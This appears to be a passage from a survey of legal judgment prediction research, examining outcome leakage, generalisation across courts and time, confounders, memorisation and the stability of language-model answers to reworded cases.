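A language model answered fixed questions about each document and wrote a short summary. Software then turned the summaries and full texts into vectors and found the most similar earlier cases. A decision-tree method made the forecast from this material, along with the type of case, the parties and the status of any motions.

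The forecasts were right for 61% of test documents, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. A version without the text, the similar cases or the records of judges and law firms was right for 58%, so together these added only about 3 percentage points. The most useful information was how similar earlier cases had ended.

When Lera and colleagues compared cases of similar length, later filings did not make forecasts more certain. Some forecasts from pre-decision text can be useful even when average accuracy is low. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95 to 97% of the time, though only about one document in 20 received such a forecast.

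### Facts only, then more, in Indian appeals

Nigam and colleagues wanted to imitate the moment when an Indian case comes before the judges. They used a role labeller to extract the facts from ILDC judgments, then added other parts step by step. The table gives the F1 scores of three prompted language models.

| Input | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.637 | 0.682 | 0.695 |
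| + statutes and precedents | 0.653 | 0.709 | 0.696 |
| + lower-court rulings | 0.645 | 0.728 | 0.717 |
| + arguments | 0.669 | 0.722 | 0.737 |

All three models scored 3 to 4 points higher when given all the material than when given the facts alone. Adding statutes and precedents raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by only 0.1 points, although Nigam and colleagues write that such material significantly improves prediction. Asking the models to think step by step raised the scores for facts alone by 1 to 2.4 points, about as much as some of the added material did.

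Every part of the set-up came from the finished judgment, which makes it less realistic than it sounds. The statutes and precedents are the ones the court chose to cite, whereas a lawyer has to guess before the hearing which ones will matter. Even the lower court's ruling appears only as the higher court described it.

The arguments are the most doubtful addition. The labeller appears to follow the scheme of Bhattacharya and colleagues, in which "argument" means the court's own discussion. If so, the last row of the table includes some of the court's reasoning. In the bus driver's appeal, a sentence such as "we see little force in the company's submission" would reveal the result.

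Models that read ILDC judgments without the closing order score much higher than models that read only the facts. A hierarchical model built on InLegalBERT had an F1 of 0.636 from the facts, while Prasad and colleagues' MESc, built on the same encoder, reached 0.841 from the longer text. XLNet had an F1 of 0.622 from the facts and an accuracy of 77.8% from the longer text. F1 and accuracy are roughly comparable here because the test set is nearly balanced.

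The difference of 16 to 20 points cannot all be attributed to the court's reasoning, because the studies used different networks on top of the encoders and the facts-only study used a larger version of XLNet. MESc's reported scores are also the best of several runs. The role labeller probably missed some facts, which would lower the facts-only scores, and let some reasoning through, which would raise them. A clean comparison would require training the same model twice on the same judgments, changing only which parts of the text are included.

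Such a comparison would still not measure leakage within the facts section. Even without the court's explanation, a model restricted to that section still has the court's version of events. An F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 on these facts therefore does not estimate how well the models would do on the parties' own documents.

### Outcomes in summaries of UK tribunal cases

Watson and colleagues searched for leakage in short summaries of the facts, about 80 tokens long, that a language model had written from UK Employment Tribunal decisions. The language model's instructions were designed to keep out the outcome. The prediction models took as input these summaries and a description of each claim, such as "discrimination due to age".

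DeepSeek, another language model, labelled the 32,030 training claims as won, lost or "other". A human expert decided the correct labels for the 1,128 test claims from the full judgments.

Two law PhD students then read the summaries and descriptions of the test claims. In 289 claims, or 26%, at least one of them found that the text revealed the outcome. Some phrases were explicit, such as a statement that the tribunal had struck out a claim, and others only implied the result. Nearly all the trained classifiers scored higher on these claims than on the others. The exception counted only single words, so it could not recognise a phrase like "was unfairly dismissed". These claims may also have been easier for other reasons, so the higher scores alone do not prove that the models used the leaked phrases.

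Watson and colleagues tested how much of their best model's accuracy came from text written after the decision. The model was a classifier that used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. They used DeepSeek to check every phrase, and it flagged 200 (4%) as likely to reveal an outcome. They then removed the flagged phrases at different stages or used only those phrases.

| Phrases the model could use | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
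|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| All in training, but no flagged phrases in testing | 60.9 |
| No flagged phrases in training | 61.6 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |

The flagged phrases were enough to score 56.1, above the law students' score of about 51, even though the students had the same summaries and descriptions. But removing the phrases before training lowered model scores by less than a point. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use leaked outcomes when these are available but also learn from other information, so judgments remain usable if researchers check them for leakage first.

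The small drop supports part of that conclusion, since it shows that this classifier did not need those 200 phrases. But the experiment does not show that the remaining text was free of leakage, for three reasons.

The list of phrases was rough. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the professor on 53% and with the candidate on 67%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is also part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, so a claimant could write it before any hearing. Some of the 56.1 therefore probably comes from the type of claim rather than from a leaked result.

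Phrases also overlap. The words "the claimant failed to show" contain the three-word phrases "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to show". Removing only the middle one leaves two others that could each give the model the same information.

Finally, deleting phrases cannot restore what a summary leaves out, such as an employer's main defence omitted because the tribunal rejected it. The drop of less than a point therefore measures the effect of removing these 200 phrases, not of leakage as a whole. Watson and colleagues could not test their models on the forms that claimants and employers submit, because researchers mostly cannot get access to them.

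DeepSeek also predicted the outcomes directly, scoring a macro-F1 of 0.47 with no examples and 0.54 with five. Even these scores could reflect another kind of leakage, since the model may have memorised published cases during training.

### When court debate works as well as judge-written facts

One Chinese study found almost no loss of accuracy from using material that predates the judgment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Legal Judgment Prediction with Multi-Stage Case Representation Learning*, collected 70,482 private lending cases, each with the plaintiff's claims, a transcript of the court debate and the judgment. The transcripts averaged 950 words and the judges' fact summaries averaged 143.

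Their model, MSJudge, predicts whether the court will support, partly support or reject each claim. It works in four steps:

1. It turns each statement in the debate into a vector that also records who was speaking.
2. It uses attention to find the statements most relevant to each claim.
3. It estimates whether ten kinds of fact apply, such as whether the loan is a married couple's joint debt.
4. It combines these estimates with the debate and the other claims in the case to predict each result.

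| Input | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-written facts | 86.6 | 75.8 |
| Claims and debate, trained with fact labels | 86.5 | 74.8 |
| Claims and debate, trained without fact labels | 84.6 | 73.6 |

Micro-F1 equals accuracy here because each claim has exactly one result. Courts fully supported about 75% of the claims, so always predicting "support" would have scored about 75%.

MSJudge used the fact labels from the judgments only in training. In testing, it estimated the facts from the debate. This meets the condition set by Medvedeva and McBride, who accept judgments as training material if the test input predates the decision. Developers could train a model on the court's findings in published judgments without asking users to supply those findings.

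The results may differ from those at Strasbourg because the documents written before the decision contain different information. A communicated case gives one side, while a debate transcript includes both parties and any witnesses. This makes it more plausible that missing information caused part of the drop at Strasbourg. Lending disputes also tend to depend on a few recurring questions, such as whether the loan existed and when repayment was due, so the judge's account may add little.

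MSJudge predicts from the hearing transcript, so its forecast comes too late for someone deciding whether to sue. The transcript also includes the judge's questions, which may hint at the points the judge finds decisive. The forecast could still help a court prepare a judgment or help the parties consider a late settlement. MSJudge's score doesn't measure how well the model would predict from the plaintiff's first account of the loan.

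### Forecasting the next hearing

Another way to avoid leakage is to predict each step of a case from the record of earlier steps, as Rosen and Culotta did with clerks' notes from 19,459 criminal hearings. The clerk records each hearing before the next takes place, so the input is written before the outcome occurs.

The overall F1 of 0.57 combines easy and hard predictions. The score was 0.99 for the first appearance, which almost every case has, and 0.80 for the appointment of a public defender. It was 0.37 for a guilty plea, 0.34 for a jail sentence and 0.13 for the prosecution accepting the charges. Routine steps raise the average, and many of the decisions that matter most to a defendant are still hard to predict.

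Removing the notes lowered the F1 only from 0.57 to 0.53, because the model still had the charges, the defendant's history and the results of earlier hearings. When Rosen and Culotta restricted the test to the final outcome of the case, a model given the full record up to that point scored 0.57. A simpler model given only the charges, the defendant's demographic details and the court section at the start of the case scored 0.49.

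Predicting from clerks' notes avoids leakage, but inconsistent format still causes errors. Search patterns extracted the 20 kinds of event from the notes, and they miss any event that a clerk described in wording they don't cover. The model is then trained as if the event had not happened, and the test counts a correct prediction of it as wrong. A manual check of 100 notes found no false extractions, but it could not measure how many events the patterns missed.

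Rosen and Culotta built the model to examine how courts work and say that nobody should use it to make or influence decisions about defendants. In one domestic abuse case, it gave a 99.5% probability that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the court issued no such order. This large gap between forecast and outcome led the researchers to discover that a document was missing. The clerk's note explained that the court had received no information about the victim.

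### When the finished judgment is the right input

Text written after the decision is a problem only if someone presents the result as a forecast. Medvedeva and colleagues think outcome classification can help identify which facts and arguments matter to a court, and might reveal inconsistent decisions or bias. That work requires the court's own account. If judgments against employers often mention missing maintenance records, researchers can learn something about how the court justifies its decisions, even though nobody could use a model trained on those judgments to advise the bus driver.

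The outcome is already known in such a study, so the explanation of a prediction matters more than the accuracy score. Medvedeva and colleagues could inspect which word sequences their support vector machine weighted most heavily. The top 100 averaged about 2.5 words for final judgments and 1.4 for communicated cases. The longer sequences may come from the court's standard phrasing, so a researcher would have to check whether they describe the dispute or only reflect how the court writes.

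Published judgments can also supply factors for a later forecasting system. Medvedeva and McBride cite a study that extracted the parties' incomes and debts to predict damages for mental suffering. The developer has to check that a user could know each factor before the decision. For example, the value of a claim could mean the sum the claimant asked for, which is known at the start, or the sum the court decided on, which is known only afterward.

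## Does accuracy carry over to other courts and later cases?

Researchers usually test a model on cases from the same court and years as its training data, but a lawyer would use it on an undecided case, perhaps in another court. Accuracy may fall on such cases because the law has changed, the court writes differently, or the model relied on features unrelated to law.

### Random splits and splits by date

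Before training a model, researchers set some cases aside for testing. If they choose these cases at random, a model tested on a case from 2015 will have trained on cases from both 2014 and 2016. If they split the cases by date, every test case is later than every training case.

Suppose a new law in 2018 requires employers to prove that a dismissal was fair, where previously employees had to prove that it was unfair. If the cases are split at random, the training set includes many dismissals under the new law, and the model can learn that employees now win more often. If they are split at the end of 2017, the training set includes no dismissals under the new law, which is also the situation when someone uses a model just after the law has changed.

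Malik and colleagues deliberately split ILDC at random. They argue that a useful system should work equally well on today's law and the law of twenty years ago, and that two judges of the same era can differ as much as two judges decades apart. They add that a system limited to contemporary judgments would probably fail in practice, because the law may have changed by the time the system is ready.

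Malik and colleagues' goal is reasonable, but a random split doesn't test whether a model meets it. ILDC's training cases span 1947 to 2020, so the model rarely has to predict outcomes under law that is new to it. If statutes change as fast as they expect, that is a reason to test on later cases. A random split does suit a researcher filling in missing outcomes in an archive.

*ChronosLex* (T.Y.S.S, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) lists ILDC among the datasets whose random splits give overly optimistic scores. It distinguishes gradual change, such as shifting attitudes to privacy, from the abrupt change that follows a new statute or landmark ruling. It also measures how word use changes in Strasbourg cases about the same articles. On a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies, the older training cases differed from the test cases by 0.306 and the recent ones by 0.247. With equal amounts of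 training data, models tended to do better when their training cases were closer in time to the test cases.

A single split by date can also mislead if the test years are unusual. For example, the model that Medvedeva and colleagues trained on Strasbourg judgments did unexpectedly badly on cases from 2020. T.Y.S.S and colleagues therefore repeat the test over successive periods, each time training on all earlier cases and testing on those from the next period.

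Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) provide some support for Malik and colleagues. In *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, they released a dataset of 85,000 appeals to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2000 to 2020, split by date. They found "no sign of performance fluctuation across years" in the German-language cases, but the training cases end in 2014, so this finding covers only a few years. The share of German-language appeals that succeeded fell from 24% in the training set to 20% in the test set.

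### From one Indian court to another

*NYAYAANUMANA and INLEGALLLAMA* (2024) introduced NyayaAnumana, a corpus of 702,945 cases, including short "daily orders", from India's Supreme Court, high courts, tribunals and district courts. One of its test sets appears to come from the same period as the training cases, and another covers January 2020 to April 2024.

Accuracy did not fall on later cases. After training on Supreme Court cases alone, InLegalBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.820 on Supreme Court cases from the earlier period and 0.875 on the later ones. But the later judgments were also longer, averaging 4,470 words compared with 2,731, and more of the appeals succeeded (68% compared with 51%). The input also appears to include the court's reasoning, and the phrases judges use to explain a result may change more slowly than the law.

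Moving to another court made a bigger difference. The table shows InLegalBERT's macro-F1 on cases from 2020 to 2024 as the researchers added more courts to the training set.

| Training cases | Supreme Court | High courts | Tribunals | Daily orders and district courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court only | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.696 | 0.761 |
| + high courts | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.869 |
| + tribunals | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.854 | 0.877 |
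| + daily orders and district courts | 0.855 | 0.894 | 0.828 | 0.888 |

When trained only on Supreme Court cases, the model scored 10 points lower on high-court cases and 18 points lower on tribunal cases than on Supreme Court cases. Adding high-court cases made the training set about 14 times larger and raised the tribunal score by 10 points, but the Supreme Court score barely changed, so the benefit did not come simply from having more data. Then adding tribunal cases raised the tribunal score by another 6 points.

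The scores in the last row are less certain than the others because the paper's appendix lists identical scores for a different training set. One of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

### Changing the language, area of law or country

*An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022) used the Swiss cases to test other kinds of transfer. The figures below are macro-F1 scores out of 100 for XLM-R, an encoder trained on text in many languages.

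| Test cases | Matching training cases | Other training cases |
|---|---|---|
| German | German: 68.2 | French and Italian: 58.4 |
| French | French: 69.9 | German and Italian: 58.7 |
| Italian | Italian: 65.9 | German and French: 68.1 |
| Penal law | Penal law: 84.5 | Civil law: 45.5 |
| Civil law | Civil law: 64.2 | Penal law: 55.8 |
| All Swiss cases | Swiss, with translations: 71.5 | Indian, translated: 50.5 |

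Italian is the exception because the dataset has only 3,072 Italian training cases, and the approximately 57,000 German and French cases were more useful for training. Training on all three languages, with machine translations of every case, produced scores of 70.3 for German, 72.1 for French and 72.3 for Italian. A court with few cases in one language can therefore use cases in the others as training data.

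The score on Italian cases rose from 57.1 in the original Swiss benchmark to 68.2 in the 2022 study with encoders made for each language. Niklaus and colleagues think much of this gain came from correcting how the software filled the empty space after short documents. The low original score was therefore probably due in large part to a programming problem rather than to the language.

The model trained on civil law scored barely higher on penal cases than always answering "dismissed", which scores about 44. The one trained only on Indian cases also failed on Swiss cases. Adding the Indian cases to the Swiss ones raised the score from 71.5 to 72.2, which Niklaus and colleagues attribute mostly to the extra data, not to similarities between the two legal systems.

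Training on the Indian judgments may have failed mainly for reasons other than differences in law. The ILDC texts include the court's reasoning, while the Swiss texts contain only facts. The model also read only the first 2,048 tokens of each document, but the most useful part of an ILDC judgment is near the end.

Legal text from another country may be more useful in pre-training, before the model learns to predict outcomes. GPT-J's pre-training data included US court opinions. Prasad and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning on Indian and Strasbourg cases, it did better than encoders pre-trained on more closely related legal text. But GPT-J is far larger and processed four times as many tokens, so the US opinions may not explain its better results.

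### Is it the format or the law?

Tribunals and supreme courts apply different law and write differently, so a lower score on tribunal cases could come from either difference. The ILDC and NyayaAnumana datasets allow a better comparison because both contain Supreme Court of India judgments from the same website. InLegalBERT, trained on NyayaAnumana's Supreme Court cases, scored 0.820 on that dataset's Supreme Court test set but 0.715 on ILDC.

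*NYAYAANUMANA and INLEGALLLAMA* attributes the drop to errors in how ILDC's makers prepared the text. Their program was meant to expand abbreviations, such as "co." to "company". But a full stop in a search pattern can stand for any character, so "co." also matched the "con" in "concerned" and "consider", turning them into "companycerned" and "companysider".

Damaged words may not explain the whole 10-point drop. The paper also mentions case outcomes left in ILDC's text by mistake, but these should make prediction easier. The two corpora label mixed outcomes differently, and different amounts may have been cut from the end of their judgments. Repairing the damaged words and repeating the test would show how much of the drop they cause.

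The Swiss results suggest that the subject of a case can affect predictions even when the format is stable. Swiss judgments typically have the same four sections, yet moving from civil to penal law lowered the score by 39 points. No study here measured the effects of law and format in one experiment. A researcher could do this by rearranging tribunal decisions to look like Supreme Court judgments, without changing their content, and testing the model on both versions.

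### Features with no legal weight

Some models fail on new cases because they rely on confounders. Strictly, a confounder influences both the text and the outcome, but researchers also use the word for any feature that correlates with the outcome but has no legal weight. One example is the judge's name, which Malik and colleagues removed from ILDC.

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports several confounders in a dataset of about 11,000 cases from that court. The task was to predict whether the court found any violation. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible applications, which the dataset labels "no violation" even though the court rejects such applications without examining their merits.

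The facts of these inadmissible cases nearly always begin with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In other cases, that information is in a separate procedure section, which the dataset omits. The word "represented" therefore signals "no violation", and inserting it into the facts of a case with a violation reversed the model's prediction. Paragraph numbers also indicated the type of case, because facts that follow a procedure section start at a higher number.

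When T.Y.S.S and colleagues deleted the numbers from the test cases and left the rest of the text alone, the model's macro-F1 fell from 81.2 to 51.2. This is direct evidence that a change in format alone can make a model's predictions much worse. The model had relied on the numbers even though they weren't necessary for accurate prediction, since a model trained without them scored 82.7.

Niklaus and colleagues avoided this problem in the Swiss benchmark by leaving out inadmissible appeals. But a lawyer can't always know in advance whether the court will accept an appeal for review.

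### Training a model to ignore confounders

Other confounders were harder to find. T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained small decision trees to predict the outcome from individual words and short phrases. They listed the terms the trees used, removed them from the text and trained new trees, repeating this several times. An expert on the Strasbourg court then sorted the terms into legally relevant and irrelevant ones, which took much less work than marking up whole judgments. The team also treated the length of the facts and the country the case was against as confounders.

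The next step was adversarial training. The model has an encoder, which turns the text into numbers, and a classifier, which predicts the outcome from them. For each confounder *k*, the team added another network, called a discriminator, that tries to identify the confounder from the same numbers. For example, it might guess the country. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce its own error, Lₖ, while it adjusts the encoder and classifier to minimise:

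L(outcome) − Σ λₖLₖ

Because of the minus sign, the encoder is trained to make the country hard to guess, and λₖ sets how much this counts relative to predicting the outcome correctly. The software does this by reversing the sign of the discriminator's gradients before they reach the encoder.

The team then checked whether the model used the same parts of the text as legal experts. If an expert had marked five paragraphs as relevant, the team took the five that most influenced the prediction and calculated what percentage the expert had also marked. The adjusted model in the table received no paragraph numbers and had a discriminator for every confounder.

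| Task | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, adjusted | Overlap, random choice | Overlap, original | Overlap, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 81.2 | 81.5 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| Articles the applicant relied on | 68.4 | 66.8 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 |
| Articles violated | 58.8 | 58.1 | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Articles violated, given those relied on | 68.2 | 69.3 | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 |

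Accuracy changed little, but agreement with the experts rose by 4 to 6 points. On the first task, the original model's overlap with the experts' choices was barely better than random, despite its macro-F1 of 81. The adjusted model still chose mostly paragraphs that the experts had not marked, so it may rely on other, unidentified confounders. The test sets were small, with at most 50 cases each, and a co-author of the study decided which terms were distractions.

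Whether to remove a confounder depends on who will use the model. A litigant who only wants to know the odds may prefer a model that takes the judge's record into account, as the US forecasts by Lera and colleagues do. A court could not use the judge's record to justify a decision. The model would also lose any accuracy it gained from that record when the judge retired.

### Cases a language model already knows

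A large language model may have been trained on published judgments and commentary on them. When asked to predict the outcome of one of those cases, it may repeat the known result instead of working it out from the facts. Raina and colleagues found such memorisation in early experiments, especially with well-known Strasbourg cases.

Suppose a model recalls the result in a share *r* of the test cases and is right in a share *a* of the others. Then:

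measured accuracy = r + (1 − r)a

A model that is right about 65% of unfamiliar cases but has memorized 40% of the test set will score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79%. Splitting a dataset by date isn't enough to prevent this, because the company that built the model may already have trained it on the later cases. If every test case was decided and published after the model's training data ends, the model can't have memorized any of them, and the test measures its accuracy on unfamiliar cases.

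Raina and colleagues therefore collected 30 cases published from April 2025 onwards. But GPT-5.4's training data runs to 31 August 2025, so the model could have seen about half of them. The results give little sign that it remembered many. If it had recalled half of the 22 cases used for scoring and answered "violation" for the rest, its expected accuracy would have been about 89%, but it scored 77 to 82%. With so few cases, though, one or two remembered results would be impossible to detect.

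Tests like this also go out of date, because each new model has more recent training data and must be tested on more recent cases. A court may have decided only a few dozen suitable cases by the time the model is tested. ILDC ends in April 2020, so a current language model could have been trained on all of it. The 80% accuracy that Nair and Anish reported for GPT-4o mini on 56 ILDC cases may be partly due to memorization.

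A model may do worse on cases decided after its training data ends because it memorised earlier cases or because the law has changed. Comparing cases from the few months before and after that date would help separate these explanations. The law seldom changes much in so short a time, so a sharp drop in accuracy between two similar groups of cases would point to memorisation.

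## How stable are large language models when the same case is worded differently?

A large language model can give different answers about the same case for three reasons. Its output has a random element, so the same prompt can produce "allowed" on one run and "dismissed" on the next. The answer can also change with features that have no legal weight, such as the order of the arguments, the layout or the parties' names. Finally, the answer can depend on how well each side argues, although judges should also take this into account up to a point.

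Sensitivity to order, layout and wording matters most for judgments that vary in format, because two courts may present the same dispute differently. Random variation also matters, because a researcher who changes the layout and gets a new answer needs to know how often the answer changes when the same text is run again. The quality of argument is less directly relevant, but it can matter when a judgment describes one side's case more fully than the other's.

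### The same prompt, twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured random variation in models' answers on 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to change the names and condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They then asked three other models, 20 times per case, which party should win. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero.

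| Model | Cases with conflicting answers | Answers matching the court's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A case counted as conflicting if even one of its 20 answers differed, so a user who asks twice would get different answers less often than the table suggests. If a model favours one party in 14 of 20 runs, two new runs will disagree about 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, compared with about 10% if it favours that party in 19 of 20. Many of the conflicting cases for GPT-4o and Gemini had nearly unanimous answers.

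It is unclear why the answers vary at temperature zero, because the companies do not publish how they run their models. One possible cause is rounding, which changes slightly with the order in which a computer adds numbers. A provider may send identical requests to different machines, which may add the numbers in different orders.

A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in the weight they gave to the arguments or interests. These were hard cases that had divided the judges, so answers to routine cases are probably more stable. The summaries were also short, at 439 to 963 words, so the study provides little evidence about full judgments. Gemini was slightly less stable on the longer summaries, but the other two models showed no such pattern.

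No one seems to have repeated this 500-case test on newer models. The closest is a smaller experiment by Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They used 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They tested 20 set-ups, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning. When they supplied only the facts and the legal question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%, all at their higher reasoning settings. These figures can't show whether models have improved since the earlier study, because that study counted cases with any disagreement.

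Results outside law are similar. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 models at grading other models' answers. On average, repeated grades agreed 94% of the time on an easier benchmark and 91% on a harder one.

### Reversing the order of the arguments

Suttle and Lillis also reran some of their trials with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The table gives the results for six of the 20 set-ups. The third column shows an estimate of how often two identical prompts would produce different winners.

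| Model | Usual answer, no arguments | Expected disagreement between identical runs | Winner changed when order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 3–6% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 8–15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 7–13% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner 3.1 | 88% | 12–21% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88% | 12–21% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 28–40% | 58% |

If a model gives its usual answer in a share *s* of runs on the same case, two runs disagree with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). For GPT-5.1, that is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 13% if every case is equally unstable. The probability is only 7% if all the variation comes from a few cases in which the model gives each answer half the time.

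Suttle and Lillis conclude that order substantially affects almost every model. The evidence is strong for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers changed at least three times as often as random variation would predict. GPT-5 nano changed its answer more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer 11% of the time, which is within the range expected from random variation, so the test gives no clear sign of an order effect for that model. These comparisons with random variation are rough because the variation may be different when the prompt includes arguments.

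Eight of the 20 set-ups significantly favoured either the party presented first or the party presented second. Mistral Small, for example, chose the first party only 35% of the time. If one court always summarises the appellant's case first and another starts with the respondent's, such a model could give different answers for identical disputes.

### Names, typing errors and line breaks

In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of calling the parents in a Czech divorce case Parent1 and Parent2 instead of Adam and Eve. They gave one parent one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent, and asked four models how to divide the children's time. They ran every combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers from 2,880 runs.

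The table shows the average percentage of time that each model gave the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Extra gap with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 15 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 0 |

The last column is Eve's lead over Adam minus Parent2's lead over Parent1, in percentage points. This adjustment is necessary because Eve and Parent2 had taken parental leave, earned less and came second in the text, which could affect the answer even without names. After the adjustment, Llama's apparent bias toward Eve disappears.

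Claude's large gap needs checking because the program may sometimes have recorded the other parent's share. When the problem was repeated violence towards the children, Claude gave Eve an average of 67% of the time, compared with 8% for Adam and 3% for either unnamed parent. Eve's figures had a standard deviation of 34 points, which suggests a mixture of very high and very low answers. Recording errors are hard to confirm because the team generally did not keep the full text of successful answers. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not test them for statistical significance.

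Whether a preference for mothers is an error depends on the task. Czech law is gender-neutral, and the prompt told the models to apply it. But Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, so a model forecasting actual rulings might be more accurate if it favoured mothers.

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) distinguishes inconsistency, where a model's decisions change with a label, from bias, where they move systematically in one direction. Llama's answers on intravenous drug use show inconsistency without an obvious gender bias. It ruled for Adam and Eve about 22% of the time each, but for Parent1 38% of the time and Parent2 32%. Researchers often replace names with labels to anonymise judgments, and this result suggests that doing so can change a prediction.

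Typing errors can also affect a model's answer. Lou and Shin misspelled every second, third or fourth word in their law exam questions, and the accuracy of the three small models they tested generally fell. Clerks' typing errors in ILDC are probably much rarer. Lou and Shin also removed line breaks, but only in texts to which they had added irrelevant sentences, so their results do not show the effect of layout alone.

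None of these studies changed only the layout of a judgment and checked whether a large language model still predicted the same outcome, so it is unknown how much layout affects current models. The closest evidence comes from the older encoder that relied on paragraph numbers in Strasbourg cases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a tool for this kind of test, which reformats or paraphrases text and checks whether a model's grade stays the same.

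*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which covers grading in general, reports that a model can become more consistent across repeated runs while becoming more sensitive to wording. Improving that consistency would therefore not necessarily make predictions more stable when a case is reworded.

### Rewording the instructions in a war crimes appeal

The wording of the user's instructions matters as well as the wording of the case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. The question was whether a general who supported an army that committed atrocities was guilty even if the support was not specifically directed at those crimes.

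Spamann and Klöhn had given this case to 31 US federal judges in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either remorseful or defiant and the precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version at a temperature of 0.7.

GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when precedent supported it, and about 22 percentage points less often when precedent opposed it. Whether the defendant was sympathetic had no significant effect. The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and precedent had no significant effect on them. Law students in a later version of the experiment behaved more like GPT-4o.

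Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decides like a student, though they acknowledge that there is no objective standard for choosing between the two ways of judging. Their conclusion is debatable, since the model followed the precedent and ignored a factor that the experiment treated as legally irrelevant. But GPT-4o's decisions were clearly a poor forecast of these judges' decisions in one version of the case, where the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only 40% of the judges did.

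Changing the instructions while keeping the same case file changed the results:

- When asked how 25 federal judges would vote, GPT-4o predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in all four versions, so the precedent hardly mattered.
- When told to take sympathy into account, it still showed no significant sympathy effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared.
- When asked, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right, it gave precedent more weight than before, and the defendant's character began to matter.

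Posner and Saran say the scholar prompt made GPT-4o more like the judges. But they also report that the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

A developer therefore cannot assume that "decide this case" and "predict what the court will decide" will produce the same answer.

Posner and Saran repeated the original experiment with several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Nearly all followed precedent. The exception was GPT-4.1, which went against precedent at a temperature of 0.7 but followed it at 1.0.

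The defendant's character affected four of the eight set-ups that read all the documents in full, once in the opposite direction to the human judges. It affected none of those that read summaries of the longest documents. Differences between the models are a more plausible explanation than the one Posner and Saran suggest, which is that summarising removed the cues about character. Summarising is unlikely to have done so, because those cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which every model received in full. All these results come from a single appeal, so other cases may give different results.

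### When one side argues better

In their main experiment, Suttle and Lillis measured how much a better advocate changes the result. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of the 15 appeals. Each judge model then read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates. The advocates' sides were random, so each advocate should win about half its contests if the quality of the argument makes no difference.

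The measure of persuadability for a pair of advocates is:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' win counts, and n is the number of contests. If one advocate wins 72 of 100 contests and the other 28, p = 44 / 200 = 0.22. The maximum, 0.5, means that one advocate always wins.

The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of contests on average across all pairings, depending on the judge model. The first column of figures below gives the win rate in the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. The other two columns come from a separate test in which the judge model first decided the case without any arguments and then read one argument for the opposite side.

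| Judge model | Stronger advocate won | Changed its decision after one argument | Changed it when also shown its first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, then 3.1 Pro | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 11% |
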